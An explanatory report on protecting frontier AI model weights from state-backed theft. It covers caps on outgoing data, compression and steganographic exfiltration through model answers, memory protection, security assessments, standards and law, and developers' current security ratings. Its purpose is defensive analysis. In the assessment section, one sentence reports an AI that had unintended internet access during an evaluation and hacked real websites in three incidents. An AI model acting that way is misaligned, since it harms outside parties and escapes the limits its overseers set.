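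Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models may compress better, and mention 160-fold compression for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. For that model they measured only how close the rebuilt weights were to the originals, not whether the model still worked. Multiple-choice exams can also miss errors that matter in longer tasks. A model with a 1% chance of an extra mistake at each step may do almost as well on an exam, but it would get through a hundred-step programming task without an extra mistake only 37% of the time.

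A developer choosing a cap should still plan for a small file, because fourfold compression is common practice and would already cut the 23 days to under six. For a 125-gigabyte copy to take 122 days, the cap has to be about 12 kilobytes per second.

The paper has a practical gap that favours the defender, because compressing terabytes of weights takes a lot of computation on the victim's servers, where someone may notice it. Brown and colleagues think a thief could compress the file in small pieces to stay below alarm thresholds.

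### Three changes to the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of defending the file by changing the weights.

They first trained a model while penalising patterns that its rows of weights had in common. This made the weights 3–10% harder to compress, which would add one to three and a half hours to the 35-hour theft in the example.

A proposed "moving target" defence rewrites the weights at intervals, changing the numbers but not the model's answers, so that pieces stolen before and after a rewrite do not fit together. Its developers found that a thief can undo much of this with standard linear algebra, by converting every piece to the same form before comparing them. They recovered a single layer with little computation, though relearning the whole model at once was much harder. The defence might still be worth combining with a tight cap on outgoing data, which forces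 the thief to steal the model in pieces over many days.

The researchers prefer the third option, a forensic watermark. The developer hides a 128-bit message in a layer's weights that records when and where that copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the researchers could still read the full message after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. The watermark does not prevent theft, and the developer needs to see the stolen weights to read it. It could help trace a copy that a criminal puts up for sale, but not one that an intelligence service runs only on its own computers.

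### A physical cap around the weights

Control SC-7(10) in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, requires an organisation to prevent data from being smuggled out and to test that it can do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts this control to model weights. It is a draft by a non-profit task force that consulted security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others.

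The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network in a single building. Under SC-7(10), hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. The developer sets the limit based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. It also monitors for unusual traffic and hidden data.

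Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within the cap. Systems that need a lot of data can move inside the enclave. The model's private reasoning, which may be much longer than its final answer, can stay inside too. A powerful model can send out only the plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside can write the code.

All of this assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Whether that is true depends on who uses the model. The draft says that developers for whom it is false need other controls, but it doesn't name them.

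For an unreleased model that only staff use, the assumption holds reasonably well. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the 2,000 staff of Merrow, the fictional developer, would need 60 megabytes a day in total. Merrow's staff also run AI agents that write far more than people read, so suppose it allows a hundred times as much, or 6 gigabytes a day. Stealing 2 terabytes would then take at least 333 days, and stealing a 125-gigabyte copy would take 21 days.

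It fails for a service with very many users. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, who would receive 3 terabytes of text a day at ten pages each, more than the size of the whole model. If every user also gets one image a day, the total rises to about 153 terabytes. The real volume of text may be lower or higher. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is a fifth of the amount they assume, but use has grown a great deal since.

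A thief could not use all the outgoing capacity, because customers would stop getting answers and complain within minutes. But the cap has to exceed average traffic, or the service would fail at busy times. If text traffic averages 35 megabytes per second and the cap is twice that, a thief could send the 125-gigabyte copy through the spare half in an hour without delaying anyone's answer.

The developer can do better by capping outgoing data from each server separately instead of from the whole site. Suppose the 3 terabytes a day come from 1,000 copies of the model, each limited to 3 gigabytes. An intruder who controls one copy needs 42 days to send out the 125-gigabyte file. An intruder who controls 100 copies can send a different part of the file from each and finish in ten hours. A published kernel flaw that works on every server can therefore defeat per-server caps, so the developer still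 needs to patch GPU servers quickly.

Brown and colleagues suggest moving image and voice generation to separate servers, so the machines holding the main model would send only text. Compressing that text would also allow a lower cap on outgoing data.

Training across several sites breaks the assumption that little data needs to leave a data center. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, with roughly one adjustment per weight. For a trillion-parameter model, one exchange a day at 2 bytes per weight comes to 2 terabytes, or 23 megabytes per second around the clock, which is enough to copy the whole model out every day. Ordinary training would exchange updates far more often.

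Thiergart and colleagues would forbid direct network links between enclaves and have staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. They offer one speculative idea, which is to let each site train separately and synchronise once a day by courier. They also leave open whether encryption devices, even several in series, could protect a long-distance link against a state. If so, the restriction could be relaxed.

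Anthropic has moved back and forth on isolation. In 2025 it called its egress limits a step towards networks with no outside connection. By May 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, initial discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, though without matching physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". These would presumably serve limited groups of users first, since isolating a mass-market service would be much harder.

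### Weights hidden in answers

Even if every other way out is closed, an intruder who controls the server can hide data in the answers it sends to customers, a technique called steganography. The intruder opens many accounts, asks harmless questions, and has the server word the answers to encode pieces of the weights. Someone who reads the answers sees ordinary text.

Brown and colleagues calculate the time this takes as

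T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each user receives a day, N the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They take a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, compression to 1/32, 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of 10%, which is about what published methods achieve for text.

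| What each account receives daily | Time without compression | Time with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

The paper's tests don't support compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size without a clear loss of quality. At 1/16, the times in the last column double. The 200,000 accounts are the upper end of the paper's estimate of how many could go unnoticed.

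The estimates assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The compressed text-only theft then succeeds 83% of the time, while the uncompressed one almost always fails. If the daily chance is 1%, the compressed theft succeeds 15% of the time. For text, the outcome depends more on detection than on anything else in the table, but a service that sends out speech gives the defender almost no time to detect the theft.

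Checking a model's answers makes it harder for an intruder to hide data in them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the server uses random numbers to pick one. A trusted machine with the same weights and random numbers can repeat the calculation for a sample of answers and check that the server picked the right words. If an intruder changes the choice of words to carry data, the answers won't match. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a few unaltered answers won't match either. The check has to tolerate these mismatches, so an intruder can still hide a small amount of data.

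Brown and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues that combines this approach with upload limits. Under the same upload limit, a check that reduced the hidden share from 10% to a hypothetical 0.1% would stretch the 188 days to more than 50 years.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype of "inference verification", which works on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all model output that passes between its internal systems, so that any later change can be detected. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault so far. Anthropic designed the check to prevent tampering with its models' output, but it would also restrict an intruder trying to smuggle weights out, provided the checking machine runs separately from the servers it checks. Otherwise an intruder could use the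 same stolen administrator's login to take over both.

### Protecting the weights in memory

A cap on outgoing data is easier to defend if the intruder cannot read the weights. In the agenda *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry and government ranked two hardware projects among the ten most important, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth.

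Confidential computing is the chip feature that shuts out even a server's administrator. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's version encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and controls who may read the GPU's memory. The weights sit in that memory unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The common description of confidential computing as encrypted GPU memory is therefore not quite accurate for current chips.

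This access control is the part that matters against an intruder who has become root through a kernel flaw, because it can block the intruder from reading the memory. It does less against someone who can tamper with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues also note that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, and that nothing yet prevents an intruder from stealing the weights by combining several permitted operations.

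Every machine in the chain has to support the protection. According to Jain and colleagues, it slows responses by roughly 10–20%, and most models currently run without it.

CloakLM protects models by scrambling the locations of their weights in memory. Serving software normally loads a model in large, continuous blocks and in a predictable order, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out which part is which. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It also fills the connection between the processor and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it. The software keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model runs as before.

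Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from memory copies. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of weights with the normal layout, but not even 64 megabytes with CloakLM. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over the connection from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It had no measurable effect on the speed of answers, but loading a 14-billion-parameter model took about 16 seconds longer.

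CloakLM defends against another customer on shared cloud hardware or a technician with a probe. It assumes that nobody has compromised the server running the model, so it doesn't protect against an intruder who got root through a known flaw and can read the map. Eight hours is also a short test against a state, which could spend months of computing time on a memory copy it already has. Eight minutes matters little to a spy who stays for four months. The program may still be useful for copies on rented hardware, where the owner of the building is one of the risks.

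### Ways around the cap

An egress limit covers only the network connections it is installed on. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so a technician or a planted employee can carry out in a minute what would take 23 days to send over the network under the limit. The SL5 draft adds to this risk by moving large transfers to physical drives, but those drives are encrypted, so a thief would also need the key.

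Encryption keys are only a few dozen bytes long, so no usable cap on outbound data would stop an attacker from taking them. A developer therefore has to keep encrypted backups behind the same cap as the weights themselves, or keep the keys in hardware that never releases them.

A developer's own egress limit also does not apply to copies that its cloud partners hold. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams has to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said in 2025 that partners must have equivalent security, and listed requirements such as access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but the list does not include an egress limit. A partner might have one anyway, but a state that finds one company's limit too strict would probably look for a looser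 one at the others.

Some people must be able to move weights because the developer regularly sends new models to the data centres that serve them. Anyone allowed to start such a transfer could steal the weights through the approved fast route without an exploit. A second approver and a fixed list of destinations make this harder. Anthropic's 2025 and February 2026 documents both say its protections do not aim to stop insiders with this kind of access or state hackers who specifically target the company.

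An intruder who controls the device that enforces a cap on outgoing traffic can raise the cap. Software limits often run on firewalls and routers, and the Chinese hackers who rewrote routers' access rules could have changed a speed limit just as easily. A developer that relies on such a device should patch it as urgently as the servers that hold the weights, and measure outgoing traffic on a second machine from another maker to detect a changed limit. A line with a low physical speed has no settings to change, but someone still has to check that nobody has plugged in another line.

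## Judging a developer against security standards

A developer can tightly limit its outgoing data and still lose its weights through a cloud partner, or patch quickly but leave an old account open. An assessor therefore has to examine all the defences together before a government, a customer or the company's own board relies on them. The assessor may work for the company, a regulator or an independent firm.

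### How an assessment works

The assessor first decides which class of attacker the developer should withstand. Without that target, the assessor could easily measure only what the developer does well. For a developer that expects state hackers, the target would be SL4 on RAND's scale.

NIST's assessment guides describe three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. Testing matters most, because a company can polish its documents and rehearse its interviews.

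| The company's claim | Evidence to ask for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| We fix known flaws quickly | Publication and installation dates for every machine near the weights, slowest machines first | Scan the machines and compare the results with the records |
| Few people can read the weights | All accounts with access, including automated ones, and more than a year of read logs | Try to read a decoy file next to the weights from an account without permission |
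| Nobody could send the weights out unnoticed | The cap on outgoing data and the alarm thresholds | Send out a dummy file the size of a compressed model and time the reaction |
| We would catch an intruder | Reports of past attack exercises, including the embarrassing ones | Run a new exercise without warning the monitoring staff |

Published plans give an assessor something specific to check. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), last updated in May, still includes a non-binding list of planned controls from October 2024. The list includes restricting devices that fall behind on critical updates until they are patched, and planting fake model weights as bait for intruders. An assessor could ask how many laptops lost access last year because they were missing updates. If none did, either every employee updated promptly or the company has not put the rule into effect.

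Sampling is a poor way to check whether a developer has patched its servers. If 5% of its 5,000 servers are unpatched, a random sample of 60 will miss all 250 of them about 5% of the time. An intruder needs only one unpatched server, so the assessor should scan every server near the weights. The scan also has to cover machines missing from the company's inventory, which the assessor can look for in network traffic and purchase records.

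Red-teaming, in which hired hackers attack a company's systems, is realistic but proves less than companies suggest. If an attack had a 45% chance of success, five independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so five failures don't rule out a serious weakness. A realistic test of SL4 would also need a team of 100 and a budget of up to $10 million, to match an OC4 attacker. Few companies would pay for that even once, and hired hackers aren't allowed to bribe employees or threaten their families.

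Testers' findings depend heavily on how much access they have. According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI use. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

Developers can also be wrong about their own outgoing connections. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the AI had unintended internet access during one Anthropic evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents involved test systems, not the servers that protect the weights, but they are a good reason to try sending a file out instead of asking the developer whether it would get through.

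Suppose Merrow, the fictional developer, hires an assessor a year after it chose to defend its weights against OC4. The patch records are excellent, but the scan finds 40 spare GPU servers that someone switched on in the summer and never added to the inventory. Their kernel has three publicly known flaws. The read logs show access by the 25 approved people, the research team with its exception, and a backup account that nobody can explain. The assessor sends out a 125-gigabyte dummy file. The cap holds the transfer to 1 megabyte per second, but nobody reacts for nine hours, by which time a quarter of the file has left. The cloud provider refuses to show its own patch records.

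The assessor reports that Merrow meets SL2, will not meet SL3 until it deals with the servers and the account, and is far from meeting SL4. The report lists the cloud as "not examined". An average score would have hidden these gaps, and if the report had not mentioned the cloud, Merrow's management might have assumed that the assessor found no problems there.

### The general standards

The main American security standards do not mention model weights, but an assessor can borrow a good deal from them.

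NIST SP 800-171 covers companies outside the government that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information. The edition the Pentagon uses for its contractors has 110 requirements, from access control to staff training. It requires companies to correct known flaws "in a timely manner", without giving a number of days.

Defence contractors with such information had to implement the standard by the end of 2017. Russian hackers were still regularly getting into contractors' networks from 2020. Contractors vouched for their own compliance in those years, so the intrusions may show that some had not implemented the standard, rather than that its requirements are useless. The Pentagon has since begun to require outside assessments for many contracts. An AI developer that asks the public to trust its own account of its security is in roughly the same position as the contractors before that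 change.

NIST SP 800-172 adds 35 requirements for protecting information that skilled, persistent groups are likely to want. They include approval by two people for critical operations, a security centre that runs around the clock, active searches for hidden intruders, and regular penetration tests. These requirements suit model weights better, and the Pentagon requires 24 of them for its most sensitive unclassified programmes. An AI company has to follow either standard only where it handles such federal information, and its training cluster may never handle any.

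NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls from which federal agencies and other organisations can choose. Many leave details for the organisation to set, including the deadline for fixing flaws, so one company can comply with a three-day deadline and another with a 90-day one. An assessor therefore has to check which deadline the company chose. The control against smuggling data out isn't in NIST's baseline even for high-impact systems, so a developer could meet that baseline and have no cap on what leaves its servers.

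### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, starts from SP 800-53 and lists what a developer must add to resist the most capable states. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues thank security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

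The whole network for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models would be air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. It could still cover several sites, including offices, if two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between them. Inside this network, the weight enclaves described earlier would run only software that staff have tested and digitally signed. Experiments designed by AI models would run outside the enclaves, because nobody can review all that code in advance.

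The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that let one person through at a time. Employees would have one of five levels of trust, with deeper background checks, closer monitoring and stricter obligations at each higher level. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected zones without an escort, and they would need a second person with them. Developers would inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeits, and quarantine outside training data until someone had screened it for hidden attacks.

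An air gap removes most of the ways an outsider could use a publicly known flaw to get into a network, but known flaws inside the network are still dangerous. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010, reached networks without an internet connection partly on USB sticks. It spread from machine to machine through several flaws, one of which Microsoft had patched in October 2008. Moving patches across the gap also takes staff time and delays them, so an isolated network may well have more old flaws than an office network. An assessor should apply the same patching deadlines to both.

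Parts of the draft depend on things developers do not control. Chip makers need years to add the hardware protections it asks for. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of poisoned data an unsolved research problem, and they doubt that private background checks can replace government clearances. Under the government's own building rules, an official approves each secure room. In the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager does this, so the approver would work for the company that wants to use the room. Outside assessors would be especially useful there.

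### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. They must follow it or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply with modest protections if it describes them accurately. It may also leave details out of the published framework if disclosing them would endanger its security.

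Companies must report critical safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign service copied a model and nobody was hurt, this rule would not require the developer to report it.

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign it state which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least outside non-state attackers and insiders, and keep a register of every place where the weights are. The Code covers states only as "other expected threat actors", which leaves a developer some room to decide that it doesn't expect them. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

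The Code is much stricter than California about disclosure. Under the Code, a company that learns someone has taken its weights is supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Neither rule helps if the company never notices the breach, and neither makes the report public. An assessor can still ask what the company has told regulators under both rules and compare it with the internal incident log.

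### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it. Nobody has published the assessments.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post by attacksurfaceai, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These judgements agree, but they may rest on the same conversations and public documents.

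*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. Gupta instead reports Anthropic's reply that it has invested heavily in protecting its weights. OpenAI did not dispute the rating in its reply, which said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relied partly on unnamed people.

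Anthropic's objection is fair, but an assessor outside the company cannot see all of its weaknesses or its unannounced defences. The assessor could miss a forgotten server, for example, or an employee whose activity is not logged. Most of Anthropic's publicly known serious weaknesses came out because the company or an invited tester disclosed them. If RAND worked from outside, it probably missed some defences and some weaknesses, so the true security level could be higher or lower than the one reported.

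The rating is also too coarse to show how exposed a company is to known flaws. A company that lacks one part of the SL3 benchmark, such as a full insider-threat programme, is below SL3, and so is one with hundreds of unpatched servers. "At or just below" covers both, although a state using public flaws would find it much easier to steal weights from the second.

Google DeepMind's published goals are also modest. According to the blog ailabwatch, the company recommends about SL4 for the stage at which AI has more or less taken over AI research, and about SL3 for systems slightly below that. These are only recommendations, and ailabwatch sees nothing in the company's published plans that makes them credible.

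Anthropic agrees with much of the criticism. In its August 2026 risk report, it wrote that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use novel chains of zero-days. According to rud.is, it added that no frontier developer protects against these attackers. It expects the problem to get worse because its models are improving faster than its defences, and because better protection against distillation makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's current policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry but does not commit the company to it. He argues that a company that calls SL4 necessary should at least be trying hard to reach it.

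### A state that uses only known flaws

Anthropic's August statement excludes novel zero-day chains from the attacks Anthropic claims to withstand, so the claim seems to cover a state that uses only public flaws. The 2025 version of its policy is less encouraging. It promised protection against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", as quoted by ailabwatch, and gave novel attack chains and compromised insiders as examples.

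The August wording seems to include the case that matters most here, a state team ordered to get Anthropic's weights and equipped only with published flaws, while the 2025 wording seems to leave it out. Even without a zero-day, an intruder has arguably built a novel attack chain by combining a known gateway flaw, a known kernel flaw and a badly configured login in an order that nobody has tried before.

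Going by RAND's scores, such a team would at first not be much more dangerous than a criminal syndicate, and a developer that actually meets SL3 should be able to stop most of its attempts. The state's advantages come later, because it can keep a team on one target for a year, have an exploit ready within hours of each new patch, and wait quietly inside the network for the next flaw to appear.

If the reported ratings are right, the shortfall below SL3 is more worrying for attacks through known vulnerabilities than the much larger distance to SL5. A developer well inside SL3 would probably force a state to use a more expensive method, but one that falls short because it patches slowly might lose its weights through known vulnerabilities alone. Outsiders cannot tell which description fits OpenAI or Anthropic, though patch records for the machines near the weights would do much to settle the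 question.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics saw it as weakening the standard shortly before the company had to meet it.

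The footnote later became central to a dispute about cloud providers. According to the forum post mentioned earlier, Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to resist corporate espionage, because an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft who wanted a copy of Claude could perhaps get it through their company's control over the hardware.

One reply is that such an executive counts as a sophisticated insider, whom the new footnote excludes. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The post's critics and supporters both found this odd, since it makes the head of a rival company an Anthropic insider. Another reading is that cloud providers are suppliers, for whom the policy has separate requirements. Anthropic's security chief replied in the discussion that ASL-3 protections cover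 its cloud environments without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners.

The post's complaint was that Anthropic was not keeping a written promise, not that its defences were worse than other companies'. On the published evidence, the accusation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic requires equivalent security from its partners, and this would satisfy the promise if they comply, but no outsider has seen a partner's logs.

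An assessor could learn more by asking each provider who can read the memory of the machines that run Claude, and how quickly the provider patches the software layer beneath them. State hackers would want the same information, because a published flaw in that layer could be as useful to them as an executive's permission to access the weights.

An outside review of Anthropic's risk reports might settle questions like this. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request one. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done so for the August report.

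### Can anyone keep a file in daily use from a determined state?

Sceptics point out that governments lose classified files fairly often, despite clearances, guards and isolated networks. In 2016 a CIA software engineer stole the agency's hacking tools from an internal network isolated from the internet, and WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. A CIA task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that easily includes the size of a large AI model. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of having it published, the agency might still not know about the theft. Sceptics argue that if the CIA could not protect its own hacking tools, a young company with thousands of staff has little chance of protecting a file that its servers read every second.

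The best answer to them is in the same report, which describes shared administrator passwords, no effective control of removable drives, and poor records of what users did on the network. An assessor could have found these ordinary failures in a week. The theft shows that isolation without monitoring fails, but it is weaker evidence about isolation with monitoring. An insider carried it out, so it also does not tell us much about what a state could do using only software flaws.

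The US government's use of Claude for classified work is weak evidence that a company can protect a model at that level, though some commenters take it as proof. A classified network is meant to protect the government's data, and a small installation for a few thousand cleared users is much easier to guard than a public service.

The SL5 draft largely avoids the objection by changing how people use the file. It mainly considers a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more inside the company than on sale. The developer could keep that model on an isolated network with no customers. This does not help with a model that serves millions of people.

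How long a developer needs to keep a model safe depends on what it is trying to protect. If a state has a 20% chance each year of stealing a particular model, the model has an 80% chance of staying secure for one year and about a 51% chance of staying secure for three. Delay may be enough to protect a lead, since after a year the model may have lost most of its commercial value to its successors. But it would still be dangerous as a tool for hacking or weapons work, because a thief can run it without the developer's safeguards, so delay probably isn't enough to keep that capability out of a government's hands for good.

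### Security against the pace of development

In November 2026, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work, and the company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

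Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of what AI now finds across the industry. An assessor would want to know how serious the issues were and which systems they affected. The total matters little if most were harmless settings on test machines. But if a few hundred were known flaws on servers near the weights, the company was less secure in the summer than its published controls suggested.

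The company is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. This reduces exposure to published flaws, because nobody issues a CVE number for a program that only one company uses, and it would close the kind of route that Cathedral took. However, nobody outside the company is looking for flaws in the new software to help fix them. A state that got hold of the code could search it for as long as it liked, and every flaw it found would be a zero-day. The change clearly improves security against attackers limited to public flaws, but it may weaken security against those with their own researchers.

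Mathur reports that Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that gap. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead and the delay shortens it by exactly six weeks, then, judged by the lead alone, the delay must lower the chance of theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a large reduction for six weeks' work. This calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do without its safeguards, and the alignment work that the same six weeks allowed. It also assumes that the American lead shrinks when one company pauses. Other American developers kept going, so much of the loss probably fell on Anthropic.

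Leaving security to each company is difficult because a company that acts alone bears the whole cost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, and they came just after Anthropic's shares started trading. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* argues that competition pushes safety and security measures aside, and notes that Anthropic acknowledged this pressure when it weakened its safety commitments earlier in the year. A rule for all developers would spread the cost. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules that include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access, whom Anthropic has already begun to admit. If those evaluators may also examine weight security, Anthropic will find it harder to answer the next bad rating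 by saying that the assessors had no inside access.

### The case for government help

Rosen wants the government to give developers expertise and classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies "should frankly be required" to do a lot more. Anthropic says protecting its best models is a national security matter that requires companies and government to co-operate.

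Government help is most justified where a company lacks the legal power or the information to act. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has started targeting a particular developer, or that an intruder has compromised one of its suppliers. It can check a job applicant's foreign contacts in ways an employer cannot. Thiergart and colleagues think that adequate vetting for SL5 may need classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation. Government hackers could also give a developer a fairly realistic OC4 test, which private firms rarely offer.

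Government help with security has drawbacks. Staff who grew up in China or Iran might lose access to their own research, and some would leave. A government that guards a company's models will probably want a say in how the company uses them. The US government's security record, including the CIA's tools and the NSA's patching trouble in November, is not reassuring either.

Defending against published flaws takes less secret government information than any other part of the problem. CISA lists the flaws that attackers use, the makers publish most of the patches, and a frontier developer can pay engineers to install them. For those flaws, Neuberger's demand for a requirement makes more sense than Rosen's request for support. Congress could extend CISA's patching deadlines to the machines that hold frontier weights, and ask an independent assessor to check the longest time taken to patch a server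 as well as the median.
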